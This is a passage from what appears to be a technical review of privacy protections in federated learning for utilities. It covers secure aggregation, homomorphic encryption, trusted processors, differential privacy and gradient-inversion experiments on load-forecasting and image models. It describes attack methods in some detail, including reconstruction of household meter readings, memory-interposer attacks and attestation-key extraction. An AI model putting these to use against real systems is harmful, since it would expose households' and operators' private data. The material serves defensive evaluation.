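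In practice, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange and expands it into a long list of masks, one for each weight. The guarantee holds only while nobody can break the key exchange. A large quantum computer could break it, so an operator whose data stay sensitive for decades should ask for a quantum-resistant exchange.

The public keys for this exchange travel through the server, which could substitute its own. Bonawitz and colleagues accept the risk because phones have no independent way to recognise one another, but a small group of utilities could exchange keys directly. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds commitments and signed messages that constrain a dishonest server later in the round, but still assumes that keys are registered honestly at the start.

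Later protocols remove the masks in other ways or do without them. *LightSecAgg* (2021) reconstructs the sum of the surviving clients' masks in one step instead of repairing each dropout. In *DisAgg* (2026), every client splits its update into shares for a small committee of clients. With a committee of two, A might split its 5 into 9 and −4, B its 7 into 1 and 6, and C its 3 into −2 and 5. One member adds 9, 1 and −2 to get 8, the other adds −4, 6 and 5 to get 7, and the server adds the two totals to get 15. The updates stay secret unless enough committee members pool their shares.

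For a handful of utilities with reliable connections, a protocol that tolerates dropouts may not be worth the added complexity. *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that every participant is present in every round, and in return guarantees privacy against the server regardless of its computing power. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) proves the minimum communication and shared randomness needed for this kind of guarantee when clients drop out, and better engineering can't reduce the overhead below those minimums.

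### What the sum still gives away

With only two participants, A and B, secure aggregation doesn't protect them from each other. The server sends the new model to both, so each can work out the sum and subtract its own value. If A holds 5 and the sum is 12, B must hold 7. Any group that includes everyone except one client can do the same, which is why Emmaka and Tran (2025), in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, require at least two honest clients outside the colluding group. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the colluders need only the sum and their own data.

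A sum over a few clients may also be no safer than one large batch. When each client sends the gradient of a single batch, the average is exactly the gradient of all the batches combined. Three meters with eight records each therefore give the server the gradient of a batch of 24. *SPEAR++* recovered most image batches of about that size even from a narrow layer, so the server might be able to reconstruct the records from the sum alone. It would not know which meter a record came from, but with three households it could probably guess.

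*From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, notes that inversion from the aggregated model gets much harder as the number of participants and the batch size grow. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that aggregated gradients still carried enough information for an inversion attack, and warns that this matters most in federations of organisations, which have few clients.

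The server can also compare rounds. If the sum is 15 with all three utilities and 12 in the next round without C, and the updates have changed little, C's number was about 3. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) uses participation records from many rounds to recover individual updates in this way, and *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) infers facts about single clients from sums whose membership changes. The server cannot make these comparisons if every member takes part in every round, but it can if the members are meters that take part in some rounds and miss others.

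Two analyses seem to disagree about how quickly the leak shrinks as a federation grows. Elkordy and colleagues bound the mutual information between one client's update and the sum in a single FedSGD round:

$$I \le \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{K\,d^*}{(N-1)B}$$

Here $N$ is the number of clients, $B$ the batch size, $d^*$ the number of independent directions in which the gradient varies, and $K$ a constant. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$. In experiments with a small image model, the estimated leak fell below 5% of the information in a batch once there were 20 clients. However, if the gradient varies in 1,000 directions, the first term alone still allows a leak of 37 bits per round with 20 clients, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a plant. The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, but plants with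 different processes do not.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They gave the server two candidate updates and asked it to tell from the sum which one a client had sent, so that the other clients' updates served as the only noise. With 60 to 90 clients in the round and a model of just 210 weights, the server could keep both of its error rates as low as 0.005. They explain this with a formula for how far apart the two candidates can be, measured in standard deviations of that noise:

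$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of other clients. For 210 weights and 89 other clients, $\Delta$ is at least 3.1, and for their larger model of 7,850 weights it is at least 18.8. Most models have far more weights than a federation has clients, so the other updates hide very little.

Elkordy and colleagues measure average leakage, while Ngo and colleagues measure the worst case, using the two updates that are easiest to tell apart. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out that a bound on average leakage gives no guarantee for the worst case. For infrastructure, the worst case seems the better guide, because a plant's update is likely to be unusual just when the plant is in a state worth hiding, such as an outage. However, Ngo and colleagues assume a well-informed server that can simulate the clients'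 training and already has the right update among its two candidates.

Everything above assumes that the server follows the protocol. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation regardless of how many clients take part.

### Adding numbers under encryption

Modern homomorphic encryption relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small random errors. In a toy version, the secret key is 37 and all arithmetic wraps around at 10,000. To encrypt a number $m$, a client picks a random $a$ and a small error $e$, and sends $a$ together with

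$$c = 100m - 37a + e$$

| Utility | $m$ | $a$ | $e$ | $c$ after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 121 | 2 | 6,025 |
| B | 7 | 45 | −1 | 9,034 |
| C | 3 | 211 | 3 | 2,496 |

The server adds each column and gets 377 for $a$ and, after wrapping, 7,555 for $c$. Someone with the key computes 7,555 + 37 × 377, which wraps to 1,504, then divides by 100 and rounds to 15. Real schemes replace the single numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients, which makes the key infeasible to find and lets one ciphertext hold thousands of weights.

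Homomorphic encryption can hide more from the server than pairwise masking, which always reveals the sum. With homomorphic encryption, the clients can decrypt the sum themselves, so the server never needs to learn it. How much the encryption hides depends on who holds the decryption key.

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share one secret key. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon, 2026) describes this arrangement for federations of 2 to 100 organisations. A leader, either an elected client or a trusted third party, generates the keys, gives the secret key to every client, and gives the server only what it needs to encrypt and compute. The server also has access to the size of each client's data set, which it uses to weight the average. The proof assumes that all clients are honest and none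 colludes with the server. If a client and the server collude, they can read every update, as could an intruder who broke into both the server and the least secure utility.

Multi-key encryption gives each client its own key and lets the server add ciphertexts made under different keys. Every client must then help decrypt the sum. Threshold encryption splits one decryption key among the clients so that any $t$ of them can decrypt together. With ten utilities and a threshold of six, training can continue when four are absent, but six utilities that collude with the server can decrypt any utility's update. A threshold of ten removes that risk, but then one absent utility stops the round.

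Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove their multi-key protocol secure even when the server colludes with all clients but one. However, the proof guarantees only that the colluders learn nothing beyond the sum and their own inputs. They can subtract those inputs from the sum to find the remaining client's update, so keeping an update private still requires at least two honest clients.

Decryption can also leak the key. In the toy example, the value before rounding was 1,504, while a sum of 15 should give 1,500. Anyone who knows the true sum and sees the unrounded value learns that the errors add up to 4. The key $s$ is then the only unknown in $7{,}555 = 1{,}500 - 377s + 4$ (with wrapping), and the only solution is $s = 37$.

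CKKS, the scheme that Saengtong and colleagues use, returns such approximate values by design. Another common scheme, BFV, gives exact results by rounding the error away, but Morona-Mínguez and colleagues report that attackers have recovered keys from exact schemes too, by provoking occasional decryption mistakes. Keys are at risk when clients pass decrypted results to the server, or when they decrypt jointly and others can see the partial results. The usual remedy is smudging noise, a large random error that hides the small one, but it can easily double the size of the messages. The protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues needs only small noise because it tracks the encryption errors and cancels them during decryption. Their proof assumes that participants follow the protocol.

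Additive encryption and masking both hide bad updates along with good ones. A single malicious client can distort the average, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider it unclear whether more robust rules, such as taking the median, work with existing secure aggregation.

### Protected processors and their physical weak point

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of the server's processor. Clients encrypt their updates for a program that runs there. The program decrypts the updates, adds them up and releases only the sum, while the processor encrypts everything the program keeps in main memory. Elkordy and colleagues note that such designs are meant to provide the same guarantee as secure aggregation. Because the program has access to the decrypted updates, it could also compare them and reject a suspicious one.

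Attestation gives clients evidence that they are sending their updates to the right program. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The signed report usually also covers the firmware version and the program's public key. A client checks the signature, compares the hash with that of a program it has reviewed, and only then encrypts its update with the public key.

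*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that current TEE designs that protect whole virtual machines implicitly trust the cloud provider running the machine, but their attestation reports don't identify that provider.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Current processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext under a given key. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the ciphertexts and infers secrets from their patterns. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several memory addresses point to one physical location and extracts secrets through the overlap. A third attack published that year, WireTap, used an interposer against the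 server version of Intel's SGX.

These attacks can undermine attestation. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the complete provisioning certification key from Intel's TDX, a technology for protecting virtual machines. That key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, so an attacker who has it could presumably produce valid-looking reports for an unprotected program. The attacker could extract the key from their own machine, without touching the utility's server. Clients can guard against this by accepting reports only from machines they have registered. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) pursues a related idea, evidence that a protected machine is running in a real data centre.

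Installing an interposer requires physical access to the machine. A guarded data centre denies that access to outsiders but not to its owner, whom the technology is supposed to exclude. A substation or pumping station may stand empty for weeks, so a protected processor there offers much weaker assurance. Fixing the weakness requires redesigning the memory encryption inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for such a redesign. Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

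Restricting physical access to a processor does not always protect its attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

### Clipping, noise and the meaning of epsilon

To define differential privacy exactly, let $D$ and $D'$ be data sets that differ in one unit of data, such as a record or a client, and let $M$ be a training procedure that involves randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

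$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a household's data were in the training set. If $\delta$ (delta) is zero, a result with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can raise that to at most 52.5%. The limit is 73% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.3% with $\varepsilon = 5$. A nonzero $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the bound fails. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a review of work that combines cryptography with differential privacy, says $\delta$ should be far below one divided by the number of records.

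The bound holds whatever anyone later does with the result. If noise was added to an update before it left the operator, the bound also covers future attacks on stored copies, regardless of the attacker's method or computing power.

Training achieves this in two steps. The first, clipping, shortens any contribution $g_i$ that is longer than a set norm $C$:

$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

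Clipping with $C = 1$ scales a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). This caps the influence of any one unit, so the designer knows how much noise will hide it. The algorithm then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. The proof depends on both the clipping and the noise. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, found that clipping and noise greatly reduced what an attacker could reconstruct from image gradients. A variant that replaced them with a penalty term in the error function kept its accuracy but failed to defend against the attack.

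Every training round weakens the privacy guarantee. If 100 rounds each have $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding them gives a total of 10, though more refined accounting proves a smaller total. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) argues that each client needs its own running total of privacy loss, because clients join different numbers of rounds and a shared total may be too high for some and too low for others.

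### Why small federations need so much noise

The effect of the noise on the model depends on the number of clients and on who adds the noise. Suppose each client's whole update is one contribution, with a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. If a trusted party adds noise once to the sum of $n$ updates, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $1/n$. If every client adds its own noise, the noises partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$ and the noise in the average has one of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

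| Who adds the noise | 10 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted party, once, to the sum | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Every client, to its own update | 0.32 | 0.01 |

These figures apply to each weight separately. In a model with 10,000 weights, the full noise vector is about 100 times as long as the noise on one weight. Even when a trusted party adds the noise, its length is about 10 for ten clients, while the averaged update cannot be longer than 1. For 10,000 clients, the noise has a length of 0.01. Some of the noise averages out over many rounds, but ten utilities would still struggle to train a useful model this way. With 10,000 meters, the noise might hardly affect training.

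A noise multiplier of 1 is also modest. For a single release with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the standard formula in Capano and colleagues' review gives a multiplier of about 4.8, which would make every figure in the table nearly five times as large. Using a random subset of the data in each round reduces the noise needed.

When each client adds its own noise, nobody has to trust the server. Behnia and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds whatever models the server sends out, as long as the server has no other access to the client's private data. Secure aggregation does not guarantee this against a malicious server. But noise from each client can greatly reduce accuracy, even in very large populations. Capano and colleagues mention a Google telemetry system of this type that failed to detect a signal common to a million users.

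### A reading, a household or an operator

Two systems with the same $\varepsilon$ can protect very different things, because the definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as one unit of data. If the unit is a single reading, an observer cannot tell whether a household was using 0.4 or 1.8 kW at seven on a particular evening. If the unit is a household, the observer cannot tell whether that household took part at all, so the guarantee also covers its routines and holidays. The guarantee covers how a plant runs only if the unit is the operator.

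Protecting a smaller unit takes less noise. If a utility clips the gradient of each record and adds noise with a multiplier of 1 to the sum over 1,000 records, the noise on the average is only 0.001. But this hides only one record, and a night shift would show in hundreds. In *GCFL*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose differentially private training for cyber-physical systems such as smart factories. Their guarantee also covers a single record, so it would not stop a server from inferring a fact that shapes all of a factory's records. Only 27% of the 22 systems that Capano and colleagues reviewed protect everything that one user contributes.

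A guarantee for one reading also weakens when readings depend on one another. The definition covers a change to one reading with the rest held fixed, but when a family goes away, all its readings fall together. If the guarantee for one reading is $\varepsilon$, the guarantee for a fact that changes $k$ readings is only $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and half-hourly readings, a day's absence changes 48 readings, so $k\varepsilon = 4.8$, which would let an observer go from 50% to 99% certainty that the family was away.

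Noise that hides each meter reading may not hide a week's absence, because averaging the readings cancels most of the noise. If a meter added 2 kW of noise to each half-hourly reading, the average of the week's 336 readings would carry only 0.11 kW of noise. The absence would probably lower the average by more than that.

In forecasting, a per-sample guarantee can be much weaker for individual readings because training samples overlap. If a new sample starts at every reading and each sample pairs 96 readings with the next 96, every reading appears in up to 192 samples. A guarantee of 0.1 per sample could then be as weak as 19.2 for a single reading. A utility that wants to protect whole households has to cap each household's total contribution over all its samples.

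The trade-off between privacy and accuracy is most favourable when every meter is a client. Clipping the meter's whole update then protects the household directly, even if its readings are correlated, and the federation probably has enough clients to keep the added noise from greatly reducing accuracy.

### Combining encryption with noise

Only noise limits what a decrypted result reveals, but accuracy falls far more when every client adds noise separately than when noise is added once to the sum. Secure aggregation can eliminate this difference. Capano and colleagues cite Google's keyboard predictions and an Apple photo feature as large deployments that combine secure aggregation with differential privacy.

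With ten clients, each can add noise with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32) before masking its update. The variances add up, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the sum and 0.1 in the average, as if a trusted party had added it. Each client's noise is too small to protect its update alone, but secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the sum. Because masked updates consist of integers, designers draw the noise from discrete distributions.

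This works only if the clients keep their noise secret. If four of the ten collude with the server, they can subtract their own noise, which reduces the remaining variance to 0.6. To guard against this, every client would have to raise its variance from 0.1 to one sixth, so that the six honest clients supplied the full variance of 1. The standard deviation of the noise in the average would then rise from 0.1 to 0.13. Noise is also lost when a client drops out, so a careful design would have to allow for absences in the same way.

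Another combination keeps the whole training process encrypted and adds noise only to what leaves it. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, compared this with a version in which clients added noise in every round and used no encryption. On a data set of handwritten characters, the encrypted version had a lower test error (1.09 against 2.37) and a lower estimated $\varepsilon$ (4.32 against 7.26). Encryption improved both because it hid the intermediate rounds, which then needed no noise. However, the $\varepsilon$ values are estimates based on the success of a membership inference attack, not proven bounds, and a better attack could raise them.

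Encrypted training makes it hard to see whether the model is improving or a faulty client is spoiling it, so Yıldırım and colleagues occasionally release noisy copies of the model for inspection. Each copy weakens the privacy guarantee. Once they have added noise to the final model, anyone can query it indefinitely without weakening the guarantee further. If they added noise to each answer instead, every query would weaken it.

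None of these combinations solves the noise problem for a small federation that wants to hide what each operator contributes. Encryption can reduce the noise in an average over ten utilities from 0.32 to 0.1 per weight, but no further at the same level of protection, because the noise must be large enough to hide one utility's entire update, which makes up a tenth of the average.

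## Reconstruction experiments with a server that follows the protocol

In experiments with an honest-but-curious server, attacks on small load-forecasting models recovered household readings almost perfectly, while attacks on modern image models mostly returned noise.

### Load curves from a single gradient

Meijer and colleagues tested their attack, TS-Inverse, on three electricity datasets: the public Electricity 370 set, readings from London smart meters, and a proprietary set. They also tested it on hourly air-quality measurements to see whether it worked on other kinds of data. Each electricity sample paired one day of readings with the next day's, so a London sample had 48 half-hourly inputs and 48 targets. Each client computed one gradient on one batch and sent it without protection.

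TS-Inverse is a gradient-matching attack that also uses what an attacker would know about load curves. The quantity it minimises is

$$\lVert \hat g - g \rVert_1 + \lambda_P L_P + \lambda_T L_T + \lambda_Q L_Q$$

where $g$ is the observed gradient and $\hat g$ the gradient of the current guess. The first term adds up the absolute differences between the two, which makes it less sensitive to a few very large entries than a squared distance would be. The other terms are penalties, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of one penalty.

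- $L_P$, for periodicity, is the average difference between readings one period apart. If the period is a day, this term pulls the two days in a sample towards each other.
- $L_T$, for trend, measures how far the curve strays from a straight line fitted through it.
- $L_Q$ is zero while the guess stays within learned bounds and grows once it leaves them.

The bounds come from a separate neural network. The attacker computes gradients for batches of auxiliary data and trains this network to predict each reading's probable range from a gradient alone. For auxiliary data, Meijer and colleagues used the validation portion of the same data set. This favours the attacker because those readings resemble the clients' own more closely than readings from another city would.

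Penalties designed for images did not help. Many image attacks penalise large jumps between neighbouring pixels, but household load does jump when someone switches on a kettle. With a small convolutional network and Electricity 370 data, even a light penalty on jumps in the past readings raised their reconstruction error from 0.002 to 0.029.

These errors are symmetric mean absolute percentage errors (sMAPE). For $N$ true readings $s_i$ and reconstructed readings $\hat s_i$,

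$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2\,|s_i - \hat s_i|}{|s_i| + |\hat s_i|}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If the true reading is 1 kW and the attacker recovers 0.8 kW, the score is 0.4/1.8, or 0.22. A recovered curve twice as high as the true one throughout scores 0.67.

The measure gives small readings as much weight as large ones. Mistaking a standby load of 0.02 kW for 0.06 kW adds an error of 1, while mistaking a 2 kW peak for 2.2 kW adds only 0.1. A reconstruction could therefore score badly and still show when somebody was cooking.

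### How the forecasting models compared

The table shows errors on the London data with one record per batch. The fully connected network has three layers. The small convolutional network slides short filters along the series of readings. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) stacks such filters with growing gaps between the readings they combine, so that together they cover the whole day.

| Model | Past readings, best older attack | Past readings, TS-Inverse | Targets, TS-Inverse |
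|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.00008 | 0.000006 | 0.000003 |
| Small convolutional | 0.027 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| Temporal convolutional | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The reconstruction was practically exact for the first two models. The older attacks in the table also recovered the past readings well from these models, but their errors on the targets were above 1.1. An older attack that matched the full gradient recovered both the readings and the targets from the fully connected network, with errors below 0.005. A utility that uses such a network therefore can't assume that only a specialised attack like TS-Inverse could recover its data.

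The TCN result is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is larger than the average, so the attack must have worked far better in some runs than in others. On the other data sets, the TCN error on past readings was 0.10 for Electricity 370, 0.17 for the proprietary data and 0.51 for air quality.

Meijer and colleagues attribute the TCN's resistance partly to dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons in each step. The server has no record of which neurons were off, so it cannot reproduce the client's calculation exactly. Dropout is not a dependable defence, however. Valadi and colleagues cite work on images in which attackers inferred which neurons were off for batches of fewer than four records. The attack designed to infer this did poorly on the TCN, with an error of 1.08 on the London data, so it does not transfer easily to load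 curves.

The attack quickly becomes less accurate as the batch grows. Without the penalties and bounds, the error in past London readings reconstructed from the TCN rose from 0.21 with one record to 0.28 with two and 0.78 with four. An error of 0.78 is worse than if every reading were off by a factor of two.

An attacker who knows the typical shape of load curves can undo much of this protection, but how much depends on the data. In a separate comparison with four records per batch, the periodicity penalty alone reduced the error on Electricity 370 from 0.52 to 0.16, and all three penalties together reduced it to 0.12. On the London data, the best periodicity weight reduced the error only from 0.60 to 0.47, and a smaller weight raised it to 0.84. Individual London households are presumably less regular than the customers in Electricity 370.

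These best results somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve. Meijer and colleagues found them by trying several weights and comparing the reconstructions with the true curves, which a real server does not have. It would have to choose the weights using auxiliary data, and they might not suit the client. A burglar would want to identify the first day of a family's holiday, but the periodicity penalty would probably work worst on that day because it favours days that repeat the one before.

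### Recurrent models and what still leaked

Models built from gated recurrent units (GRUs) resisted reconstruction better. Meijer and colleagues attacked two designs with a single record per batch. One used a GRU to read the past day and a fully connected layer to produce the forecast, and the other used GRUs for both steps.

With the fully connected output layer, the attack could still recover the targets, which would give the server one full day of the household's consumption. The reconstructed past readings resembled the targets instead of the true past, and Meijer and colleagues suspect that the penalties copied the target values across. With GRUs throughout, the attack could not recover either day in detail, but it still extracted the trend.

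A utility choosing between two models of similar accuracy therefore has some reason to prefer the fully recurrent one, but that choice is not a substitute for encryption or noise.

### A probe for image models

When an attack on an image model returns noise, the gradient may not contain a usable signal, or the search may simply have gone astray. Valadi and colleagues devised a test to help distinguish these explanations. It starts from an image of pure noise, $x_0$, and moves in a straight line to the client's true image, $x^*$:

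$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

At points along the line, the probe takes one step towards the true image and compares it with ten random steps of the same length. If the step towards the true image reduces the gradient mismatch more than any random step does, the mismatch can guide a search at that point. The probe's result is the share of comparisons in which at least one random step did better, averaged over ten noise images and the first nine tenths of the line.

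A rate near 0 means the objective consistently points to the true image. If the step towards the true image were no better than a random one, it would win only about one comparison in eleven, for a rate of about 0.91. The probe needs about 4,000 passes through the model, while a full attack needs about 10,000 iterations, each of which takes more computation, or 100,000 with a search for good settings. The probe requires the true image, so a client or an auditor can run it before deployment, but a server cannot use it as an attack.

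Valadi and colleagues applied the probe and full attacks to three object detectors, models that draw labelled boxes around objects in an image. The server had the correct labels, and each batch held one image.

| Detector | Rate in training mode | Rate in inference mode | Attack in inference mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Noise |
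| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Noise |

In training mode, the attacks failed on all three detectors, with rates close to chance. For YOLOv8-nano, a step towards the true image increased the mismatch at 52% of the points, so a search that tried to reduce the mismatch would often move away from the image.

The two modes differ in batch normalisation, which uses the current batch's statistics in training mode and fixed averages in inference mode. YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable only with fixed averages, and developers do not normally train it that way. They might do so for a camera that trains on one or two images at a time, because the statistics of such small batches are unreliable. RetinaNet and DETR resisted reconstruction even though developers usually fine-tune them with fixed averages.

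The success of the attack on YOLOv8-nano was also nearly missed. The mismatch varied by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path, so the attack worked only in double precision. In single precision, it returned a uniform image. Other failed attacks in the literature may have similar causes.

### Full-size photographs

Valadi and colleagues also attacked image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels. They again used one image per batch and gave the attacker the label. Only the reconstruction from Swin-T had recognisable structure. Those from SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T showed little more than overall colour, and those from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were almost pure noise. With two images per batch, the Swin-T reconstruction was also almost entirely noise.

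Small changes to a model can reverse such results. SwinV2-T resisted reconstruction at full size but leaked its input when the researchers adapted its first layers to 32 × 32 images. A version of an older network, ResNet-18, that applies normalisation before each filter was vulnerable in training mode, while a version of the same size that applies it afterwards resisted. An operator therefore cannot judge a model by its name or age and has to test the configuration it will use.

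In a further experiment on small images, Valadi and colleagues started the attack from the true image with a controlled amount of added noise. Against Swin-T and SwinV2-T, the attack reconstructed images accurately from any starting point. Against the three resistant models, the reconstructions got steadily worse as the starting image got noisier, which suggests that the attacker recovered mainly what the starting image already contained.

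Reconstruction scores are hard to compare between settings. The usual score for images is structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Reconstructions from the vulnerable ResNet-18 scored only 0.054 but kept recognisable content. Matching colours and smooth areas also raise SSIM, so ConvNeXt-T's reconstructions on ImageNet scored 0.343 without containing any recognisable objects. Valadi and colleagues therefore judged success partly by eye.

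The probe also has limits. ConvNeXt-T had a rate of 0.01 on small images but still resisted the attack, so a low rate does not prove that an attack will succeed. At ImageNet resolution, the rate was 0 for every model, including the resistant ones, so the probe in its present form cannot distinguish them from vulnerable ones. A substation's cameras would probably produce images at least that large.

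Each setting also used only one image. For ImageNet, the researchers used Swin-T to pick the most vulnerable of five candidates, so another image might have exposed another model. YOLOv8-nano had random rather than trained weights.

A more important restriction is that the attacks used no learned priors, or models of what the clients' images are likely to look like. Valadi and colleagues cite an earlier attack, GradViT, that used a pretrained network as a prior and reconstructed 224 × 224 images from a vision transformer. They state that their conclusions do not cover such attacks and leave open whether the results transfer to other types of data. They also exclude from their conclusions small convolutional networks on low-resolution images, which resemble the configurations they found vulnerable.

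Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated learning software, and the paper was partly a response to a Swedish regulator's concerns about a hospital project. The company benefits if customers believe that reconstruction is unlikely. But the authors published their code, so others can check the negative results. They also searched widely for attack settings that worked and built an attack that outperformed an earlier one in their own validation test. For a utility, the paper's stated exclusions matter more than the authors' affiliation.

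### Batch size, local training and the attacker's side information

Guo and colleagues reached a similar view of image attacks in their 2025 evaluation, which varied one condition at a time. They took 64 images from each of four data sets and attacked mainly ResNet-18. Larger batches, higher resolution and deeper networks all made gradient matching less effective. Depth mattered so much that reconstruction was worse from ResNet-50 with a single image than from ResNet-18 with a batch of 64.

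Trained models leaked less than untrained ones because their gradients varied less from image to image. Batches of similar records also leaked less. In a batch of four small images, the similarity score between the reconstructed and original images was 0.74 when all the labels differed and 0.41 when they were all the same.

FedAvg's local steps appear to give less protection than Guo and colleagues conclude from their own figures. They compared a server that knew the clients' learning rate, batch size and number of passes with one that treated the update as a single gradient. With batches of 16 and five passes over the data, the informed server reached a similarity of 0.53 and the other reached 0.13. The informed server did no worse after five passes than after one.

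In federated learning, the server normally distributes the training settings, so a server that knows them is the realistic case. Guo and colleagues still consider the reconstructions from such a server unsatisfactory, but an operator should not assume that the server cannot simulate local training.

Guo and colleagues also tested attacks that learn from other data. One trains a network to turn gradients directly into images. It needs auxiliary data similar to the client's, which they consider hard to obtain in practice. That may be true of private photographs, but household load data is much easier to obtain because there are public collections of readings.

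Another attack used a pretrained image generator and searched for an input to the generator that fitted the gradient. It produced convincing images of the right kind of object, even when the researchers gave it the label and random noise in place of the real gradient. The realism therefore came from the generator, with very little contribution from the gradient. Likewise, an attacker who knows what a typical household's load curve looks like can draw a plausible one for any household, so a plausible curve is not proof of a leak.

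A third attack fits an untrained generator to the gradient. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it worked only on models that used the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. Their explanation is that the sigmoid was almost a straight line over the values that occurred, so it distorted the data less than other functions do. The fully connected forecasting network in the TS-Inverse experiments also used sigmoids, which may have made it easier to attack, and a utility could replace them with very little effort.

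### Why the results do not contradict each other

The three sets of experiments barely overlap in their conditions.

| Condition | Meijer and colleagues | Valadi and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown values per record | 96 to 192 for electricity | About 150,000 for ImageNet | About 3,000 to 150,000 |
| Models | Small forecasting networks, 64 units wide | Object detectors and modern classifiers | Mainly ResNet-18 |
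| First layer | Fully connected, convolutional or recurrent | Mostly convolutional | Convolutional |
| Records per batch | 1 to 4 | Mostly 1 | 1 to 64 |
| Local steps before reporting | 1 | 1 | 1, or several passes |
| Auxiliary data | Same data set | Only to estimate normalisation statistics | None for plain matching |

The biggest difference is the size of the record. A London sample has 96 unknown values, while an ImageNet photograph has about 1,600 times as many. Finding 96 numbers is much easier, and knowledge of daily routines makes it easier still.

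The number of weights in the model does not explain the gap. Each weight gives one equation that the reconstruction must satisfy. A three-layer forecasting network of this width has roughly 10,000 weights, or about 100 for each unknown value in a London sample. Swin-T has about 28 million, or nearly 190 for each value in a photograph. By this simple count, the gradient could determine the record in either case.

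How the model processes its input seems to matter more. When the first layer is fully connected, simple division can recover the readings. A deep image model mixes its input through many layers, so gradient matching has to work backwards through all of them. Valadi and colleagues attribute their failed reconstructions to a lack of information in the gradient, and suggest that no amount of optimisation would help. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that gradient matching cannot extract the image. Better algorithms, such as the exact methods for fully connected layers, have already recovered batches that once seemed safe.

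The findings agree where the conditions overlap. Adding a second image ruined the reconstruction from Swin-T, and adding three records had a similar effect on the TCN when the attacker had no further knowledge. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT*, a 2026 survey, likewise lists larger, shuffled batches among the defences. It also warns that small connected devices may leak sensor data through their gradients, which fits the results on load curves better than those on photographs.

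*TIGER* (2026) tries to recover text, rather than images, from the gradients of transformers, the type of model behind most language systems. It assumes an honest-but-curious server. Control traffic consists of discrete commands and addresses, so it may have more in common with text than with photographs, and the image results may not apply to an operator's intrusion detector.

### Defences under direct attack

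Most of these experiments attacked unprotected updates. Repeating an attack with a defence in place shows how much the defence hinders reconstruction, but only for the attacks tested.

Meijer and colleagues tried three defences on the fully connected network with Electricity 370 data. The table compares TS-Inverse with Learning to Invert, an older method that trains a network to turn gradients into readings.

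| Defence | TS-Inverse, past readings | TS-Inverse, targets | Learning to Invert, past readings | Learning to Invert, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
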